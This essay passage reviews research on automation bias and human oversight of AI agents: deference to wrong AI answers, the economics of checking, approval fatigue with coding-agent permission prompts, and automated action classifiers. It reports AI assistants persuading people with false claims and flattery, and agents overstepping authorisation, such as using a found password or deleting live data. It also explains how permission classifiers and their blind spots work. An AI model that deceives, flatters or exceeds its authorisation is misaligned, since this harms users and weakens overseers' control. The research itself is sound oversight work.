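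In the third experiment, with 450 people, the researchers paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants without pay or feedback. The difference could fit either the effort explanation, since money makes thinking more worthwhile, or the authority explanation, since feedback shows people that the machine makes mistakes.

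*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a separate set of five experiments that varied the money on its own. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so following it did not make people more accurate.

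In one of these experiments, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 2%. The group with AI also gave fewer correct answers, 11% compared with 28%. When participants stood to gain or lose ten cents on each question, and were reminded of this each time, they consulted the AI less often. Correct answers in the group with AI rose to 16%, and that group declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% in the group without AI. Effort and motivation therefore seem to explain part of the deference, but most of it seems to remain, at least when the stakes are as small as ten cents.

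The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. The participants had little judgement to override, since few people remember the colour of a uniform. Mostly, they gave the AI's answer where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. That matters for oversight, because a bookkeeper who thinks "I don't know whether this account is genuine" has a reason to ring the supplier. In the experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when people had access to AI.

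### What conversation adds

A language model can explain its answer fluently and reply to objections, whereas a gauge or a suggested grade gives no reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that these explanations and replies make automation bias more likely, but reports finding no clinical study that tested this directly.

The closest test is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one of its four experiments, 420 students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. The researchers then had an AI assistant recommend the wrong answer to a question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. After a conversation with the assistant, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after a one-line message that only stated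 it.

Both groups saw the same kind of wrong answer from an AI after committing to their own, so neither anchoring nor the adviser being an AI explains why conversation was so much more effective. But conversation adds arguments, confident wording and replies to objections together, so the experiment cannot show how much fluency contributes by itself. The researchers had also told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims, while an ordinary agent that reports on its work has no such instruction.

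Another experiment replaced the AI with human advisers for some participants. People adopted the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and a human adviser's in 65%. The researchers called both "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often, so it may have been more persuasive because it argued better, not because people credited it with more authority.

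Arguing for a falsehood reduced the human advisers' success more than the AI's. On the last question, the humans won people over 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The study was too small to establish that these two gaps differ, but the pattern suggests that fluent language might make false claims harder to spot. An AI agent may never give the kind of clumsy explanation of why a supplier has changed banks that would make a bookkeeper suspicious.

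Flattery seems to matter as well. Participants were more likely to adopt the AI's answer in conversations where it flattered them, especially if it did so in its first message. This is only a correlation, and people already inclined to agree may have drawn more compliments. Flattery is not essential, since the model in the experiment with human advisers used it in only 8% of conversations and still persuaded most people. Its predecessor used it in 40% of comparable conversations.

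Prior knowledge protects people to some extent, as it did the experienced radiologists. Across all four experiments, people who were right and 90% confident gave in to the AI an estimated 60% of the time, compared with 82% for those who were right but only 50% confident.

### When people reject the machine

Research on forecasting algorithms has also found the opposite of deference. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let participants watch a statistical algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

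Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

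These findings are compatible because the participants were in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and chose a forecaster in advance. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of mistakes to go on, and were comparing an algorithm with a stranger. Skitka's students resembled both groups. They underrated the aid, as algorithm-averse people do, but still followed it when an instruction appeared on the screen while they were busy.

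Whether people accept a machine's answer probably depends most on whether they can see its errors. When Jones and colleagues gave students no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of them to abandon a correct answer, and one that had been right four times persuaded 38%. The difference was not significant. When students learned the correct answer after each question, the assistant that had been wrong persuaded 21% and the one that had been right persuaded 67%.

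People also seem to react more strongly to an AI's mistakes than to a person's. In the experiment with human advisers, all participants received feedback. On the last question, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. Errors therefore removed most of the AI's advantage, but it remained at least as persuasive as a person.

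People tend to defer to a machine when they are unsure, even after they have seen it make mistakes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students received feedback and saw an assistant get four out of four answers wrong. The assistant still persuaded 61% of them on the final question, which the researchers had chosen to cover something each student felt unsure about.

Someone who oversees an AI agent is often in the same position as the students without feedback. They may not know the right answer, are busy, and seldom find out quickly when the agent was wrong, so they are likely to defer to it. But once a forgery is discovered, the bookkeeper may suddenly stop using the agent altogether, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper did by hand.

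## When checking is worth its cost

A bookkeeper who stops using an agent after one forgery and one who approves all its work without reading it may both have misjudged how much checking the agent needs. Checking takes time and rarely finds a problem, so some people who stop checking a reliable machine may be making a sensible decision.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. An operator with several displays cannot watch all of them at once, so there is a best rate at which to look at each one, and that rate is low for a display that seldom shows anything important. Even an operator who looks at the best rate will miss a fault that comes and goes between two glances. To prove complacency, an investigator has to show that the operator looked less often than that. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent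 "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

The best rate of checking depends on what the system is doing at the time, and SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, says it is very difficult to define rigorously for someone who supervises a system. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to define it for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best way was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with complacency.

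Simple arithmetic shows how the best strategy can stay the same when reliability changes. Suppose a fault stays on screen for ten seconds and the operator notices every fault they look at. Looking every twenty seconds catches half the faults, looking every ten seconds catches all of them, and looking more often gains nothing. Up to that point, each extra glance takes the same effort and catches the same additional share of faults. If one glance is worth the effort, the operator should look every ten seconds, and if it isn't, they should never look. Reliability then matters only for deciding whether to look at all.

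Parasuraman and Manzey agree that calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and reply that experimenters can supply one. Their main example is a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. The experimenters worked out which readings a person would need to see to confirm each diagnosis, and found that people opened too few of them. This standard is clear, but it measures complete checking, which may not be worth the time it takes.

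The 1993 gauge experiment is better evidence that people check too little. The group that missed most of the failures could apparently have checked the gauges more often and done hardly any worse at its other tasks, so it was checking too rarely, whatever the exact best rate was.

### The price of a check

The calculation is easier for an operator who approves separate actions. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss that catching the error averts, and *c* the cost of a check. A check averts the loss only if there is an error and the operator catches it, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. The check is therefore worth making, on average, when

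*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, each uncaught error costs the firm $5,000, and a check costs $1, which is about 90 seconds of work for a bookkeeper paid $40 an hour. If the bookkeeper catches 60% of errors, each check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $3, more than it costs. If the bookkeeper catches only 13.6%, a rate that researchers have recorded among people approving an agent's actions one at a time, each check saves an average of $0.68, less than it costs. Checking breaks even when the bookkeeper catches 20% of errors.

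A firm whose checks fall below that rate could drop them or improve them. In this example, raising the detection rate from 13.6% to 60% is worth another $2.32 per payment, so the firm could spend up to that much on better checks.

The chance of error also varies between actions. Suppose one payment in fifty goes to an account number the firm has not used before, and these payments contain half of all errors. Their error rate is then 2.5%, while the rate for the rest is about 0.05%. Even the inattentive bookkeeper gains $17 by checking a payment to a new account, but only about $0.35 by checking any other. The careful bookkeeper gains $75 and about $1.50 respectively, so for them both checks are still worth their cost.

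A check that is worthwhile for the firm may not be worthwhile for the person doing it. If an error costs the bookkeeper a tenth of what it costs the firm, perhaps through a smaller bonus, even the careful check saves them only $0.30. If they also bear the full $1 of effort, it makes sense for them to skip the check. Experiments on accountability test whether this can change.

In a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposes replacing the label "complacency" with two questions: whether the person saw the risk and, if so, whether they chose to accept it. In the terms used here, someone who doesn't see the risk has underestimated *p* or *L*, while someone who accepts it may have estimated both correctly but have little to lose. Better information could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

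The rule uses averages, so it works well for a firm that makes thousands of small payments but poorly when one error could bankrupt the firm. It also doesn't account for what a check reveals about later actions. If the agent has started to misread a supplier's invoices, catching the first mistake may prevent twenty more.

### What a clean record proves

In practice nobody knows *p*, so people estimate it from experience. Aerossurance recounts a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in 2015. Track workers had walked back from their work site without incident once that day while trains were running, and assumed doing it again after lunch would be no problem.

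A hundred successes in a row prove less than most people would expect. If an agent has an error rate of *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 faultless actions in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A record of 100 faultless actions is therefore still just compatible with an error rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the careful bookkeeper's check would gain $90.

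If an agent has made no errors, dividing three by the number of actions it has taken gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a firm therefore needs about 3,000 faultless actions, which would take more than six years at forty invoices a month. The agent's developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

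These figures also assume that someone would have noticed any errors. If the operator catches only 13.6% of them and the rest are never discovered, 100 actions with no known error are compatible with an error rate of about 22%. When people check less closely, they find fewer errors, so the record looks better but is weaker evidence of a low error rate.

### When a better machine leaves more errors

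Replacing a poor machine with a better one can let more errors through if people check the better machine less. Suppose, using invented detection rates, that a machine makes errors in 10% of cases and its operator catches 80% of them, leaving errors in 2% of cases. A new machine makes half as many errors, but the operator relaxes and catches only 33% of them, leaving errors in 3.35% of cases. The operator would have to catch 60% of the new machine's errors to match the old result. If the new machine made errors in fewer than 2% of cases, it would leave fewer errors than the old machine and its operator even if nobody checked it.

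In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this effect and tested it on recruiters. In the model, a machine gives a signal about whether a job candidate is good. The recruiter can act on the signal or investigate, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer. The recruiter investigates only when the remaining chance of being wrong is large enough to justify the effort. Suppose the burden of investigating equals a tenth of the value of a right decision. A recruiter left with a 30% chance of being wrong will investigate and get the answer right. If a more precise machine lowers that chance to 8%, the recruiter will accept its recommendation and be wrong 8% of the time.

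In this model, recruiters are always right with a useless machine, because they always investigate, and with a perfect one. They are less accurate with machines in between. The model also implies that recruiters who underrate the machine make better decisions, since they investigate more. Both results assume that effort always reveals the truth. If effort only makes recruiters more accurate, as Dell'Acqua points out, a useless machine no longer leads to perfect decisions, although a more precise machine can still make decisions worse.

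For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received AI recommendations and were told whether these were about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% accurate. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications so they could get used to the task, and the results cover the remaining 32. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

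| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters' decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, though they did not click on significantly more of the information. The one-percentage-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions rests mainly on a second measure, which also took account of how confident recruiters were. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.2 points higher on its ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

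The table also supports a very different conclusion. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, uses it to argue that the recruiters were paying too much attention, and that a firm would do better to remove them from simple prediction tasks. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time if nobody had changed its recommendations, but accuracy fell to about 74% when recruiters made the final decision.

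Collins also doubts that the experiment would replicate. The instructions for the two groups differed in several small ways. One group read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that the weaker AI had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to those words, to the percentages or to the recommendations themselves. Collins thinks the difference in time is more likely to replicate. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people make less effort with a better AI, but weak evidence that a firm should choose a worse one.

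### Where to put the checks in a long task

An agent that books a trip takes many steps that depend on one another, so its operator also has to decide when to check its work. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as travel planning and converting invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

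People dealt with errors in a regular sequence. They compared the outcome with what they had wanted. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers turned this sequence into a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time for the whole task.

In the model, each step has its own probability of being right, and every step after the first wrong one counts as wrong too. If ten steps are each 90% reliable, all ten will be right 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and the first five 59% of the time.

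Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint is at step *j*. The user spends some time confirming the work at *j*. If everything since *i* is right, the task continues from there. Otherwise the first error is at some step *m* between them. The user inspects each step from *i* + 1 to *m* and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The expected time from *i* is therefore:

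time to confirm + (chance of no error × best expected time from *j*) + the sum, over every possible *m*, of (chance that the first error is at *m* × [time to inspect, correct and redo + best expected time from *m* − 1]).

The chance that the first error is at step *m* is the chance that all the steps between *i* and *m* are right, multiplied by the chance that step *m* is wrong. The algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. For each starting point, it calculates the expected time for every possible next checkpoint and keeps the checkpoint with the shortest time.

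An extra checkpoint helps most when errors come early. If a ten-step task has an error at step 2 and the user looks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a checkpoint after step 5, it has to redo only four. If the error is at step 9, the agent has to redo two steps either way, and the earlier checkpoint only narrows the search for the error.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The model's checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 people (81%) preferred them. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checkpoints made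 the task 4.5% slower. People confirmed more often with the checkpoints, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

The experiment did not compare the model's checkpoints with simpler schedules, such as a check every four steps, so some of the benefit may come from having any intermediate check. Errors were also far more common than in most real work. Six of each person's seven runs contained errors, which gave people good reason to look carefully.

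The model's main weakness for oversight is that it contains no detection rate. It assumes that outcomes are clearly right or wrong and that when a user confirms a step, all the earlier steps are correct too. In the first study, however, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. In two of those runs, it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was a mistake. In the other three, people noticed that something had gone wrong but could not find where it started, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

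An error missed at a checkpoint is harder to find later. If the agent makes a mistake at step 3 and the user approves the work after step 5, a user who follows the model and sees a wrong result at the end will search only steps 6 to 10 and won't find the cause. Under the model, checkpoints would also be further apart for a more reliable agent. That saves time, but people would then see fewer errors, and they miss a larger share of rare errors than of common ones.

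The model also counts only time, so it treats a bank transfer like any other step that takes ten seconds to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include money and risk, and could require a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. For the bookkeeper, that would mean a check before the transfer, while the loss *L* can still be prevented.

### Whether a human reviewer improves the result

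All these calculations assume that people improve the outcome when they intervene, but the recruiters with the 85% AI made it worse. Their case is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do worse in decision-making tasks. Working together showed more promise in creative tasks, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024).

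People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives an example from the study in which the task was to spot fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. This is discouraging for oversight, because firms usually automate a job when they think the machine does it better than people, and then ask people to correct the machine.

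People and AI can work better together when they reach their answers separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out. Someone reviewing an agent's work has usually seen its answer already, so their errors are more likely to match the agent's.

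A reviewer can improve on an accurate algorithm by choosing carefully when to overrule it. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 Arizona State University interview with Tian Lu, describes a field experiment on lending in which the algorithm was already highly accurate and following it was usually sensible. Loan officers working with the algorithm did better than officers or the algorithm alone, because they corrected its mistakes in a relatively small set of cases. Decisions got worse when officers disagreed with it too often.

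Lu varied whether officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Officers who saw them did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, typically ones where the factors seemed to contradict one another. The main benefit was that they rejected fewer qualified borrowers, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much which recommendations a reviewer overrules. Suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 loans. An officer who overrules it 40 times, 30 of them correctly, raises the total to 920. An officer who overrules it 200 times might catch twice as many of its mistakes, but would also reverse 140 correct decisions and bring the total down to 820. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overruling yes-or-no recommendations helps only if reviewers are right in more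 than half of the cases they overrule.

If the bookkeeper holds up a genuine payment, the mistake might cost $50 in phone calls and late fees, while letting a forged one through costs $5,000. Any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being forged is therefore worth holding, even though nearly all the held payments will be genuine. A study that scored only the share of correct decisions would show this bookkeeper making the agent's results worse.

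## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A permission prompt lets an operator stop an action before it does harm. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these prompts comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a program keeps crashing. The agent decides to run a command, a line of text telling the computer to do something, such as install a package or delete a folder. The software around the agent first checks the command against a list of rules. If a rule allows the command, it runs at once. Otherwise the agent pauses and the software shows the command to the developer, who can approve it, reject it, or approve it and tell the software not to ask about such commands again.

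OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit one folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval only to go outside the sandbox, for example to connect to the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user for this reason.

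The approval prompt may not help people much in judging an action. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), while plans and previews of file changes give people far more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine. Approving it allows any code in setup.py to run, and the developer would have to open the file to see what that code does.

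### How people get rid of prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a sign of approval fatigue. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to underreport their own carelessness.

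Developers can also stop the prompts by setting a standing allow-rule, which approves a whole class of commands in advance. A narrow rule might cover a tool that formats code, while a broad one might cover any command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which allow nearly every command. These two figures may be shares of all active users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case, nearly a quarter of active users had exempted almost all shell commands from approval. The share of users with rules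 was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Some users go further and switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started that way, and 62% of users had at some point either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", and that one configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

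These habits limit what prompts can achieve, even when people read the remaining ones carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few cases involving both. Because people report damage and not uneventful sessions, these counts don't show how much more dangerous it is to work without prompts.

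### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving them by reflex.

Users who approve nearly every action may well be complacent, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the actions, and someone who read nothing would approve 100%. Users who approve 97% reject thirty actions in every thousand, so at least 29 of the thirty are harmless, and the bad one may be among the 970 they approved.

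Most rejections probably have little to do with danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about when they step in. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

A second AI agent can answer Codex's requests to leave the sandbox, and in OpenAI's snapshot it approved 713 of 720, or 99%. A person with that record would appear not to be reading the requests. Yet in OpenAI's tests, the same reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions in a harmful way.

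Claude Code's users do push back more on plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes choices a developer is likely to have an opinion on, so the same person who clicks through commands may read it properly. But a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a detection rate either.

Comparing 39% with 3% also exaggerates the difference, because a task has one plan and many commands. If a session contains fifty prompts and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one, the chance that they reject at least one is 78% (1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>). Rejections probably come in clusters, which would lower that figure.

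### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Seeding errors directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Anthropic seeded one error for each of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no effect on the computer, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

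The testers caught the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated classifier, an AI model that judges an agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

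| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

People added very little to the classifier. Together, the two would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, when at their overall rate they would have caught about 16. Commands that are hard for the machine to recognise as dangerous seem to be hard for people too, so a human reviewer may catch few of the commands that a machine misses.

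This is much better evidence than the approval rate, since every tester faced a command they should have refused. It still doesn't show how often developers would catch such a command at work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. Developers who might wipe out a month of their work could be more careful.

Other features of the study could have made the testers look better than real users. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas agents' real mistakes are often harder to recognise. Anthropic says its agent typically oversteps by solving a problem in a reasonable way but going beyond what the user authorised, such as by using a password it happened to find. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

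The fall from 17% to 5% was measured across different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach fifty prompts, part of the fall may be due to who they were rather than to fatigue. The later commands were apparently no harder, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue remains the most natural explanation, and it matches what developers report about themselves.

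Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and wanted to replace the prompts. Its published figures omit how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that rate, readers can't judge how well the testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones, because a reviewer who refused everything would also catch every dangerous command.

### Higher detection in an everyday setting

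An independent experiment found that people can do much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and an evening wrap-up. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

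People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted actions, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They had the advantage of reviewing only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. It also helped that more than a third of the actions were unwanted, because people find errors more easily when errors are common.

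Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would probably welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. The two experiments therefore measure somewhat different things, but together they suggest that the 13.6% detection rate is specific to the prompts and setting tested, and that prompts can be much more useful.

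Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight harmless ones through and referring the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Even an accurate filter gives little protection if people approve the actions it flags, and these participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts.

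The other group wrote standing rules. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data), participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. When asked, they approved 67% of the overreach they saw. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

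Private data is the clearest case, because none of the day's tasks required the assistant to read any. A "never" rule would have blocked every such action without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known the tasks wouldn't need private data when they wrote their rules, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it didn't protect them. They also didn't notice the difference, since people in all three groups felt about equally in control.

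The experiment can't show why rule-writers approved more, because they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. People who chose "never" for private data, for example, saw no prompts about it. The experiment was also a simulation, with no real money or messages at stake.

### Letting another model answer the prompts

Many developers now see few permission prompts. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode was the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

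When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described a design in which the agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower pass that reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

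Other companies have built similar checkers. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The Qwen Code checker also works from the user's messages and the agent's commands, while the Codex checker can see part of the output of earlier commands and run its own read-only queries.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's reviewer works similarly. Of the seven requests it refused in the snapshot, four ended with the agent finding another route and three with a question to the user, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

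In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, it would block about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. A person who saw that many false alarms would soon learn to ignore the warnings, but an agent can try something else when an action is blocked.

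Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, which gives them an advantage over the classifier if they read the approval prompt.

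Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The case for automated review depends on few people being that careful. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports that case, though there are reservations about the testers' motives.

Data from real use suggest the same thing but are much weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that came from accounts that had agreed to share data and that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in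 auto mode.

This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. People who approved commands by hand may have done so because they were working on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to count as serious. Flagging could also distort the result. If auto mode's sessions were flagged more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

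### Watching instead of approving

Before automated review became the default, experienced users had already moved away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

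Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent rather than a loss of interest. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat every unread prompt as complacency. Someone who follows the agent's work on screen may understand it better than someone who answers one isolated question after another.

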